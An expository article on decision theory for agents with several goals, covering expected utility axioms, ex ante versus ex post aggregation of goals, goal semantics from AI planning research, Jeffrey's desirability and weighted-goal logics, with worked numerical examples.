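# Decision theory for agents with several goals, and how it relates to expected utility maximisation

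## Goals, options and the expected utility rule

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a committee or a firm. Most agents want more than one thing. A patient wants relief from symptoms and few side effects, and a traveller wants to arrive on time and save money. Often different options serve different goals, and the agent cannot be sure how any of them will turn out, so it needs some way to combine its goals. The standard theory, expected utility theory, gives each possible outcome one number that takes every goal into account, and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of that number. Other theories evaluate the goals separately before combining them, and some never reduce them to one number.

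### Options, outcomes and goals

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes a traveller with an appointment to keep. Walking means arriving a little late. The bus requires a ticket, and arrives early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Walking and taking the bus are the traveller's options, the things the agent can choose. An option leads to an outcome, which is a full description of how things turn out in the respects the agent cares about.

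Outcomes have to be described fully. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers living on a boat for a year and begins with two possible outcomes, one with storm damage and one without. Thoma points out that these descriptions are incomplete, because it also matters whether the money will last the year. Thoma takes a test from the philosopher James M. Joyce, under which a description is incomplete if the agent would like the outcome more with some further circumstance than without it. For an agent with several goals, then, the description of an outcome has to include at least how well each goal has been met.

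If an agent can assign probabilities to an option's outcomes, the option can be described as a lottery. For example, if heavy and light traffic are equally likely, taking the bus is a lottery with a one-half chance of arriving early and a one-half chance of arriving very late. Both outcomes include paying for a ticket.

A goal is a condition or quantity that the agent wants brought about, considered by itself. The traveller's goals include punctuality and saving the fare. Fulfilment is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which an outcome meets a goal. Arriving a little late might fulfil the goal of punctuality to degree 0.7. Fulfilment is different from probability, though the two are easy to confuse. If a coin toss settles whether the traveller arrives exactly on time or misses the appointment, there is a one-half chance of fulfilment 1 and a one-half chance of fulfilment 0, but neither outcome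 fulfils the goal to degree 0.5.

### The expected utility rule

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(L) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ)

Here o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities and u is the utility function. The expected utility rule is to choose an option that maximises this sum. Bradley gives the bus a utility of −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and gives walking a utility of −1 in either. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has expected utility 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. This is higher than the −1 for walking, so the traveller should take the bus. With these utilities, the bus is the better option as long as the probability of heavy traffic is below two-thirds.

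Each of Bradley's numbers already reflects both punctuality and the fare. Somebody has weighed the two goals against each other before applying the rule, and the rule does not specify how to weigh them.

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order of preference. If that were so, utilities would show only how outcomes are ordered, and the expected utility rule would be useless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One gamble offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the best outcome's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

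Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way round this by looking at preferences between lotteries. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the two are equally attractive. If the lottery then gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compare such scales to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

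### The four axioms

This method of measurement works only if the agent's preferences meet conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out, which textbooks now state as four axioms. In what follows, L, M and N are any lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

- Completeness: the agent either prefers L to M, or prefers M to L, or finds them equally good. A donor breaks this axiom who cannot rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty, and who does not find them equally good either.
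- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. A holidaymaker breaks it by preferring home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Someone breaks it who wants ten dollars but would refuse any risk of death, however small, to get them.
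- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, then a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportion. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

Decision theorists usually also assume that only the final probabilities of outcomes matter, so a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as a simple lottery that gives each outcome the same final probability.

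All four axioms have critics. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in incomplete preferences, which violate completeness. One objection to continuity is that people would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who say this will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The best-known counterexample is to independence and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars is replaced in both options with a 66% chance of nothing, many of the same people switch, preferring a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The replaced part was the same in both options, so by independence the change should have made no difference, and no utility function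 on sums of money yields both preferences.

The usual defence of independence is that only one branch of a lottery happens. A left shoe gains value from a right shoe because a person can wear both, but nobody gets both the tea and the water from a coin toss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this point in their book without stating the axiom. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the axiom's first appearance in print to two 1950 papers, by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. They also distinguish it from conjoint independence, which concerns the several attributes of a single outcome. The distinction matters because an agent with several goals can satisfy all four axioms even if two of its goals are like a pair of shoes, each worth little without the other. Both goals belong to the same outcome, and the independence axiom only concerns different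 branches of a lottery.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero point. The mathematics is beyond dispute. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that the function exists and is unique in this sense, and *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives another formalisation.

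The claim that rational agents maximise expected utility follows from the theorem only with two more premises, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out. The first is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. The second is that the function constructed from the agent's choices measures what the agent really wants. Both are debatable, and most disputes about agents with several goals concern the first.

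The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent wants. As Thoma explains, expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but prescribes no particular ends. The number of ends doesn't matter either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses utility to cover everything that motivates an agent, from bodily cravings to moral commitments, so that even if psychologists found 23 separate factors, a single function would still represent them all. It argues that an agent facing a decision has to make one choice, and can't choose one option on moral grounds and another on emotional ones. This is a good reason to expect the agent to combine its goals somehow, but it doesn't show that a utility function can represent the result. An agent could also reach a single choice by always putting one goal ahead of another, and such an agent can violate the continuity axiom.

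A utility function on outcomes assigns a number to each outcome, and Richard Jeffrey's theory extends this to individual goals. It gives each goal a desirability, which is the average utility over the ways the goal could come true.

### Four plans for two goals

A small example shows what the axioms determine and what they leave to the agent. An agent has two goals, A and B, and a choice of four plans. Every outcome fulfils each goal either completely or not at all. One way to score an outcome is to count the goals it fulfils. Another is to multiply the two degrees of fulfilment, which gives 1 if the outcome fulfils both goals and 0 otherwise. The table shows the expected score of each plan under both methods.

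| Plan | What happens | Counting | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A only, for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | B only, for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Plan 3 | Fair coin: both goals or neither | 1 | 0.5 |
| Plan 4 | Fair coin: A only or B only | 1 | 0 |

For Plan 3, counting gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and multiplying gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Every outcome of Plan 4 fulfils exactly one goal, so the count is always 1 and the product is always 0.

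Both scores are utility functions, so an agent that counts and an agent that multiplies both satisfy the four axioms, even though the first is indifferent among all the plans and the second prefers Plan 3. The axioms do limit where Plan 4 can rank. It is an even mixture of Plans 1 and 2, so by independence it cannot be better than both or worse than both. If Plans 1 and 2 are equally good, Plan 4 is exactly as good as either.

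Plan 3 is not a mixture of Plans 1 and 2, and its rank depends on how the goals interact. Under the expected utility rule Plan 3 beats Plan 4 exactly when

u(both) + u(neither) > u(A only) + u(B only).

Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, studied this comparison for wealth and health. They call a person correlation averse if he or she always prefers an even gamble between losing some wealth and losing some health to an even gamble between losing both and losing neither. Such a person prefers Plan 4. Someone with the opposite taste is correlation loving and prefers Plan 3. Either taste can make sense. Money may be worth less to a person too ill to enjoy it, or it may be worth more because it can buy comfort and care. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study of workplace injuries pointed towards correlation loving, while a later study by the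 same researchers, limited to minor injuries, pointed almost entirely towards correlation aversion. Eeckhoudt and colleagues make no claim about which taste people ought to have.

### Combining first and averaging first

Both columns of the table are calculated by merging the goals into one score for each outcome and then taking the expectation. This is combining first, which economists call ex post aggregation. Any rule of this kind is expected utility maximisation, whatever formula it uses to merge the goals, because the merged score is itself a utility function.

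The alternative is to average first, also called ex ante aggregation, which means taking the expected fulfilment of each goal separately and then merging the expectations. For Plans 1 to 4, the expected fulfilments of A and B are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Adding them gives 1 for every plan, just as counting did, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The order of averaging and merging also makes no difference for any weighted sum. Multiplying the expectations gives 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25.

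Plans 3 and 4 now tie, as they will under every rule that averages first, because their expected fulfilments are identical. Whether the two goals are fulfilled together or separately no longer affects the ranking. Plan 4 also now beats both Plan 1 and Plan 2, even though it is a coin toss between them. This violates independence, so no utility function can reproduce the ranking.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give a case in which the order of work reverses the choice. One action yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) on two objectives with equal probability. Another yields (1, 1) for certain. The score is the product. Averaging first gives the gamble 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 against 1 for the safe action, while combining first gives it 0 against 1. (In the original the rewards recur over time, which does not affect the ranking.)

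On their account, the right order depends on how often the agent will act. Averaging first suits a policy that one user applies many times, with results that add up, while combining first suits a policy that each person goes through once. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *It's a matter of timescale*. A company that processes many videos a day cares about its average power use and average speed, but the average outcome is of no use to a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Roijers and colleagues warn that a treatment policy may look excellent on average yet suit no patient, if it gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither.

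When a plan is run many times independently, averaging first is a good approximation to combining first, provided the "outcome" is the whole series of runs. If the agent runs Plan 4 several times, tossing a new coin each time, the share of runs that fulfil A can be multiplied by the share that fulfil B. The expected product is 0 for one run, 0.125 for two and 0.225 for ten. For Plan 3 the figures are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.275. Both sequences approach 0.25, the value that averaging first gives even for one run. For a single run this justification does not apply, and an agent that averages first needs some other reason to violate independence.

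The two orders also give different results with other formulas. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on siting a facility fairly among several people, compares the largest expected cost that anyone bears with the expected value of the largest cost. The second is never lower than the first. If we treat each goal as a person who bears a cost of 1 when the goal fails, the largest expected cost is 0.5 for both Plan 3 and Plan 4. The expected value of the largest cost is 0.5 for Plan 3 but 1 for Plan 4, because at least one goal always fails under Plan 4.

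### Pareto dominance

Some comparisons seem to need no formula. One option Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and strictly better on at least one. For uncertain options, Roijers and colleagues measure how well an option does on a goal by its expected value on that goal. None of the four plans dominates another. A fifth plan that fulfilled A for certain and B on a coin toss, with expected fulfilments (1, 0.5), would dominate Plans 1, 3 and 4 but not Plan 2. Dominance therefore gives only a partial ranking.

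Rejecting dominated options seems a minimal requirement when outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, however, an agent can satisfy all four axioms and still choose a dominated option, because dominance compares the expected fulfilment of each goal separately and ignores how often both are fulfilled together. Suppose the coin in Plan 3 is slightly biased, so that the plan fulfils both goals with probability 0.45 and neither with probability 0.55. Its expected fulfilments are (0.45, 0.45), so Plan 4, at (0.5, 0.5), dominates it. But if each goal is worthless to the agent without the other, it would choose the biased Plan 3, which has a 45% chance of fulfilling both goals, over Plan 4, which has no chance of doing so.

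## What having a goal says about preferences

A list of goals determines only part of what an agent prefers, and how much it determines depends on what it means to have a goal. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for sequences of actions, had to define this exactly. Their first definition was too crude for choosing between most plans, and later definitions tied goals to preferences and utilities.

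### All-or-nothing goals

In classical planning, a goal is a condition that each state of the world either meets or does not. A plan succeeds if it ends in a state that meets the condition, and all successful plans are equally good. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) looked at 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s and found this definition in 55 of them.

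The definition suits an agent that needs a plan that works and doesn't mind which one. It cannot rank two plans that both succeed, even if one burns far more fuel. It also cannot rank two plans that both fail, so a robot told to fetch three library books has no reason to bring two when the third is out on loan. Finally, it doesn't rank plans whose success is uncertain.

One way to handle risk is to choose the plan with the highest probability of success. Haddawy and Hanks showed that this rule always agrees with expected utility maximisation only if utility takes just two values, one for every success and a lower one for every failure. Suppose a hungry monkey, a stock example in planning research, assigns utility 1 to bananas now, 0.5 to bananas after a long wait, and 0 to no bananas. A 90% chance of bananas after a long wait has expected utility 0.45, while an 80% chance of bananas now has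 0.8, even though the monkey is less likely to get any. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that the monkey may even find many outcomes with bananas worse than many without them, for instance if it slips on a peel along the way.

Suppose an agent has two goals, A and B, and treats each as absolute, meaning that any outcome that fulfils the goal is at least as good as any outcome that does not. Fulfilling only A is then at least as good as fulfilling only B, and vice versa, so the two are equally good. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves this for any number of logically independent goals, under the name "No tradeoffs". Such an agent can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure. Fulfilling nine goals out of ten is no better than fulfilling one, and the resources used make no difference among partial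 successes.

### Goals with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle's definition avoids this by comparing outcomes that differ only in the goal. A condition G is a goal if, for every way r that the rest of the outcome could be,

(G, r) is at least as good as (not G, r).

A goal is strict if the preference is also strict for at least one r. Other features of the outcome can make a goal irrelevant, but they can never make the agent prefer that it go unfulfilled.

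An agent can have conflicting goals in this sense and care about them unequally. For example, an agent might assign desirability 10 to fulfilling both A and B, 6 to fulfilling only A, 3 to fulfilling only B, and 0 to fulfilling neither. A is a goal because fulfilling it raises desirability from 3 to 10 when B is fulfilled and from 0 to 6 when B is not. B is also a goal because fulfilling it raises desirability from 6 to 10 when A is fulfilled and from 0 to 3 when A is not. But B is not absolute, since the agent prefers fulfilling only A to fulfilling only B.

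Many other preferences fit the same two goals, A and B. Doyle and colleagues proved that separate goals imply a preference between two outcomes only when one outcome fulfils every goal the other fulfils and the two are otherwise alike. Fulfilling both goals is therefore at least as good as fulfilling one, and fulfilling one is at least as good as fulfilling neither, but an agent could prefer either A alone or B alone. An agent with no preferences beyond those its goals imply would violate the completeness axiom. Wellman and Doyle observe that, to settle every choice, the agent would also have to specify how strongly it wants each goal and how the goals interact.

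Uncertain plans can be compared using stochastic dominance, which here ranks one plan above another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the goals. It ranks none of the four plans in the running example above another. For example, Plan 3 (both goals or neither) has a higher expected utility than Plan 4 (A only or B only) under some of these utility functions and a lower one under others.

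Pareto dominance, which compares expected fulfilments, ranks Plan 4 above the version of Plan 3 with a biased coin. Stochastic dominance is a stricter condition and leaves that pair unranked.

Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how the agent describes outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine somebody who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. Neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, since the person sometimes prefers the alternative. But suppose outcomes are described by three features: wearing a raincoat, wearing one while out of the rain, and going without one while out of the rain. The first feature can change while the other two stay fixed only if the person is out in the rain, so wearing a raincoat now counts as a goal because the person always prefers it in that comparison.

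If a condition is a goal when every combination of features is possible, it remains a goal under any other description, so agents can avoid the difficulty by choosing such conditions as their goals. The person in the example could adopt the goal of never being in the rain without a coat, or the more basic goal of staying dry.

### Conjunctions and subgoals

Planning programs routinely join two goals into one, or split a large goal into subgoals and work on each separately. Under the all-else-equal definition, joining goals is usually safe, but splitting them is not.

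Doyle and colleagues proved that if A and B are both goals and concern separate matters, then "A and B" and "A or B" are also goals. For example, the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 prefers fulfilling both goals to every alternative, and prefers fulfilling at least one to fulfilling neither. The proof for "A and B" covers only goals that are simple conditions or lists of simple conditions.

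The reverse inference fails. Doyle and colleagues give a counterexample with two conditions, p and q, in which the agent's order of preference is

both, then neither, then p only, then q only.

Suppose an agent likes having both p and q best, but would rather have neither than only one. Then "p and q" is a goal, but neither p nor q is a goal on its own. For a holiday that requires a flight and a hotel room, having both may be best, while a flight with nowhere to stay is worse than staying at home, and a hotel room without a flight is worse still.

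A goal of "A or B" may also fail to split into separate goals of A and B. A traveller who needs a room for the night wants a booking at one of two hotels. Once the traveller has booked either one, a booking at the other wastes money, so neither booking is a goal with all else equal.

A program that splits a holiday into two subgoals, booking a flight and booking a hotel, may book the flight, find every hotel full, and leave its user worse off than if it had done nothing. Booking the flight first can still be the right choice. If the complete holiday has utility 10, staying at home 0 and a useless flight −2, then booking the flight is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a room exceeds one in six, because at one in six the expected utility is 10 × 1/6 − 2 × 5/6 = 0, the same as staying at home. The flight's value as a subgoal therefore depends on the chance of finding a room and can't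 be determined from the preference for the whole holiday alone.

### Deadlines and partial fulfilment

Wellman and Doyle kept goals as yes-or-no conditions and asked what they imply about preferences. Haddawy and Hanks instead gave each goal its own utility function, so an outcome can partly fulfil a goal. In one of their examples, the goal is to have block B on top of a red block, and an outcome scores 0 if B is on nothing, 0.7 if it is on something that is not red, and 1 if it is on something red.

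The utility of 0.7 means that the agent is indifferent between having B on a blue block for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of full success and a 30% chance of no success. Degrees of fulfilment in fuzzy logic do not imply any such indifference. A plan that is certain to put B on a blue block has expected utility 0.7, while a plan that has a 60% chance of putting it on a red block and otherwise achieves nothing has expected utility 0.6. An agent that maximised the probability of complete success would nevertheless choose the second plan.

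Time can enter in the same way. Haddawy and Hanks consider a goal of delivering four tons of tomatoes, where deliveries keep some value for 40 minutes from the deadline and lose it steadily. If we set the value of delivering all four tons in the first minute at 1, then each ton is worth 40/160 in the first minute, 39/160 in the second, and so on down to 1/160 in the fortieth. They compare two plans that each deliver two tons:

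- The first plan has a 50% chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes, and a 50% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 79/160 + 0.5 × 80/160, or about 0.497.
- The second plan has a 60% chance of delivering both tons in the second minute, and a 40% chance of delivering both in the first. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 78/160 + 0.4 × 80/160, or about 0.493.

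The first plan wins narrowly. On the classical definition both plans simply fail, since neither delivers four tons.

To evaluate a whole plan, Haddawy and Hanks combine the scores for the separate goals with a score for resources such as fuel. In the simplest version, the agent weights each score and adds them up. Planning programs had long added and subtracted scores in an improvised way. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, objected that such scores usually have no precise meaning. They also showed that giving a goal its own utility function already assumes that the agent's attitude to risks about that goal does not depend on how the other goals turn out.

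The philosopher John Pollock argued that an agent with such a detailed utility function still needs goals. In *Evaluative Cognition*, he calculates that just 300 yes-or-no features give 2³⁰⁰ possible states of the world, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. No agent can work out the best action for each state. An agent can instead pick a feature it values, look for plans that would bring it about, and evaluate those plans in full.

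Some experiments support this. Williamson and Hanks (1994), in *Utility-Directed Planning*, built a planner for goals with soft deadlines, and Haddawy and Hanks describe its tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems. Search rules written for all-or-nothing goals generally saved more time when the planner had to find the best plan than when any working plan would do. The rules led it quickly to a good plan, and it could then discard many alternatives that were bound to be worse.

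### Jeffrey's desirability

The all-else-equal definition uses no probabilities. Richard Jeffrey's theory makes the value of a goal depend on them. In this theory both goals and options are propositions, which can be true or false, and an option is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. If X and Y are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true, then the desirability of "X or Y" is

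Des(X or Y) = Des(X) × P(X | X or Y) + Des(Y) × P(Y | X or Y),

where P(X | X or Y) is the probability of X given that one of the two is true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, explains the idea in terms of news. If an agent prefers X to Y and learns that X is the likelier of the two, then "X or Y" becomes better news than before.

For the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0, goal B can come true with A or without it. The desirability of B is therefore 10 × P(A | B) + 3 × P(not A | B), which can be anywhere from 3 to 10. Under Plan 3, B comes true only together with A, so the desirability is 10 if B comes true and 0 if it fails. Under Plan 4, B comes true only when A fails, so the desirability is 3 if B comes true and 6 if it fails. An agent that has chosen Plan 4 should therefore be disappointed to learn that B has come true. B is still a goal in Wellman and Doyle's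 sense, but under Plan 4 all else is not equal, because the agent gets B instead of A.

The formula depends on an axiom called averaging, which says that if X and Y are incompatible, "X or Y" is neither better than both nor worse than both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes averaging as a weak version of independence that does not directly conflict with the preferences in Allais's example. Averaging still rules out some ways of combining goals. For example, an agent that multiplies expected fulfilments rates Plan 4 above both of its possible outcomes, so it violates averaging as well as independence.

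In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences fit Jeffrey's theory if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy averaging and one further axiom, impartiality. The proof also assumes that every proposition divides into finer ones. To test whether two equally desirable, incompatible propositions are also equally probable, an agent can join each of them by "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse than both, and see whether the two combinations are equally good. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whichever such proposition the agent uses. Jeffrey offered little defence of the axiom, writing that it "is there because we need it".

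Bolker's theorem determines an agent's attitudes less precisely than von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. An observer who knows only the agent's preferences may therefore be unable to tell how much of an option's appeal comes from its likelihood of fulfilling a goal and how much from the goal's desirability. Economists have tended to see this as a serious defect. The philosopher James Joyce thinks it is appropriate, because we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to reveal exactly what somebody believes.

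### The product rule for one goal

Jeffrey's formula yields a simple rule for an agent with a single goal G. Any option X can turn out in two incompatible ways, with G fulfilled or with G unfulfilled, so

Des(X) = P(G | X) × Des(X and G) + P(not G | X) × Des(X and not G).

Now suppose that the option matters only through its effect on G. Fulfilment then has the same desirability s whichever option leads to it, and failure has the same desirability f. Since P(not G | X) = 1 − P(G | X), the equation becomes

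Des(X) = f + P(G | X) × (s − f).

An option's value rises with the probability of fulfilment times the gap in desirability between fulfilment and failure. (Causal decision theorists replace P(G | X) with the probability that G would come about if the agent did X, which leaves the algebra unchanged.)

Multiplying the probability of fulfilment by s alone gives the right value only if f is zero. Jeffrey instead assigned zero desirability to a proposition that is true whatever happens, so that good news has positive desirability and bad news negative. If fulfilment and failure were equally likely to begin with, they might have desirabilities of s = 5 and f = −5. An option that raises the probability of fulfilment to 0.8 then has desirability −5 + 0.8 × 10 = 3, whereas 0.8 × 5 would give 4.

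The assumption that an option matters only through G is strong. It fails for the hungry monkey, because bananas now and bananas later both fulfil the goal but are not equally desirable. In such cases the first equation still holds, but s varies between options, so we cannot rank them by probability alone.

### Why the products do not always add up

With two goals, the natural extension is to calculate a product for each and add them. For the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0, A on its own is worth 6 and B on its own is worth 3, which suggests scoring each option by 6 × P(A) + 3 × P(B). This is wrong, because fulfilling both goals is worth 10 and not 9. B adds 3 when A fails, but it adds 4 when A is fulfilled. To find the correct formula, we start from the three outcomes that have any value:

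10 × P(both) + 6 × P(A only) + 3 × P(B only).

P(A only) equals P(A) − P(both), and P(B only) equals P(B) − P(both). Substituting these gives

6 × P(A) + 3 × P(B) + 1 × P(both).

The last term is the interaction between the goals, which the sum of products leaves out. The table shows the effect on the four plans.

| Plan | P(A) | P(B) | P(both) | Sum of products | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
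| Plan 1: A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Plan 2: B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan 3: both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Plan 4: A only or B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Like every rule that averages first, the sum treats Plans 3 and 4 as equally good whatever the weights. This error can also lead to a worse choice. If the coin in Plan 4 slightly favours A, so that the plan yields A alone with probability 0.55 and B alone with probability 0.45, the plan's sum rises to 4.65. An agent that relied on the sum would then choose Plan 4 over Plan 3, although Plan 3 is still worth 5.

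The result is worse if the products use Jeffrey's desirabilities. Under Plan 3, A and B each have desirability 10 and probability 0.5, so the products add up to 10, twice the correct value. The averaging formula applies only to incompatible propositions, but A and B come true together here, so the sum counts the same good outcome twice.

Simple addition is correct for every option if B adds the same amount with A as without it, which for this agent would require fulfilling both to be worth 9. With more goals or degrees of fulfilment, the conditions are more demanding. It doesn't matter whether the goals are hard to fulfil together. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of getting a truck to a depot by noon and having it clean, when the only road is muddy and the depot has nowhere to wash it. A clean truck may be worth just as much at the depot as anywhere else, even if no plan can achieve both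 goals. The mud affects the probabilities, which the sum already includes.

Where the values of goals interact, Haddawy and Hanks recommend merging the goals. A truck that is only fuelled or only loaded is of little use, so they treat "fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m." as one goal with two components. A and B could likewise become one goal with fulfilment levels of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Sometimes a better description of the outcomes is enough to remove the interaction. If the aim is to deliver 100 tons of tomatoes and any more are worthless, the value of an evening delivery depends on how much has already arrived. This dependence disappears if the agent counts only the tons that fall within the first 100.

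Pollock keeps the goals separate and records the exceptions. The value of P in a context C is what P adds to it:

V(P / C) = V(P and C) − V(C).

For the agent above, B is worth 10 − 6 = 4 in the context of A. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends the same formula for conditional desirability. Under this formula, if two independent goods are worth five dollars each, somebody who already has one should pay five dollars for the other, not ten. Some theorists instead define the desirability of B given A as the desirability of having both, which would be 10 here. Schwarz argues that the two definitions differ only in their zero point.

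Pollock proposes that agents add values by default and store a separate value for any combination where adding gives the wrong answer. For example, a dish of vanilla ice cream is worth less to somebody who has just eaten a dill pickle. If 150 basic features matter to the agent, it stores around 300 numbers, compared with 2³⁰⁰ entries for a complete ranking of combinations. The list stays this short only if interactions are rare. An agent whose goals mostly interact, as the flight and the hotel room do, would have to store many more exceptions.

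## Logics for weighted, graded and ranked goals

Pollock's agent adds up the values of its goals and keeps a list of exceptions for combinations that interact. Logicians have built formal languages on similar ideas. In these languages, an agent writes its goals as formulas, each with a weight, degree or rank, and a fixed rule turns the list into an evaluation of every outcome. Most of these languages evaluate outcomes, not lotteries, so whether an agent that uses one maximises expected utility depends on how it compares uncertain plans.

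### Adding up weights

The simplest method attaches a number, or weight, to each formula. A formula can be a basic condition such as p, or a compound such as "not p", "p and q" or "p or q". The utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of all the formulas that are true in it. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with the pairs (p and q, 4) and (not r, 7). Making both p and q true is worth 4 and making r false is worth 7, so an outcome that does both scores 11.

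The range of preferences that an agent can express depends on which formulas it may use. Suppose it may attach weights only to A, not A, B and not B, and call these weights a, a′, b and b′. Then

- u(both) = a + b
- u(neither) = a′ + b′
- u(A only) = a + b′
- u(B only) = a′ + b

With weights only on single conditions, the utilities of achieving both goals and neither have the same total as the utilities of achieving A only and B only. The desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 from the previous section break this rule, since 10 + 0 is not 6 + 3, so no such weights can reproduce them. More generally, Uckelman and colleagues prove that weights on literals (basic conditions and their negations) express exactly the additive utility functions, in which each goal contributes the same amount whatever happens to the others. An agent with such a function is always indifferent between Plan 3 (both goals or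 neither) and Plan 4 (A only or B only).

Conjunctions remove this limit. The agent starts with the outcome that fulfils nothing and works upwards, giving each combination of goals whatever value the smaller combinations have left out:

- "A" gets 6.
- "B" gets 3.
- "A and B" gets 10 − 6 − 3 = 1.

(If fulfilling neither goal had a utility other than 0, the agent would first give that utility to a formula that is always true.) The method works for any number of goals and any utility function. When the agent reaches a combination, every smaller one already has its weight, so the agent can choose the new weight to make the total come out right. Only one weight does so at each step, which is why Uckelman and colleagues can also show that the list is unique. The weight of a combination X is

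w(X) = sum over all Y contained in X of (−1)^(|X| − |Y|) × u(Y),

where |X| is the number of goals in X and u(Y) is the utility of fulfilling exactly the goals in Y.

The holiday that requires both a flight and a hotel room fits this scheme too. Suppose the complete holiday has utility 10, staying at home 0, a flight without a room −2 and a room without a flight −3. The weights are then −2 for the flight, −3 for the room and an additional 15 for having both.

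Expected utility is easy to calculate from such a list. It is the sum, over all formulas on the list, of weight times probability. For the desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 this gives

6 × P(A) + 3 × P(B) + 1 × P(both),

the formula that the previous section reached by another route. The simple sum of products failed there because "A and B" was missing from the list of goals. With it included, the four plans get their correct values of 6, 3, 5 and 4.5.

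### What a weight measures

A weight does not measure how much the agent wants the formula to be true. In Jeffrey's theory, "A and B" has desirability 10 for this agent, but its weight is only 1 because the weights on A and B add up to the other 9.

The weights also depend on the choice of formulas. Uckelman and colleagues show that disjunctions can also express every utility function, if the agent may put a weight on a formula that is always true. The same agent's list would then be 7 for "A", 4 for "B" and −1 for "A or B". Fulfilling only A scores 7 − 1 = 6, and fulfilling both scores 7 + 4 − 1 = 10, as before. The weight of A has risen from 6 to 7 although no preference has changed. A adds 6 when B fails and 7 when B comes true, so either number is a correct answer to how much A is worth to the agent if the question doesn't specify what happens to B.

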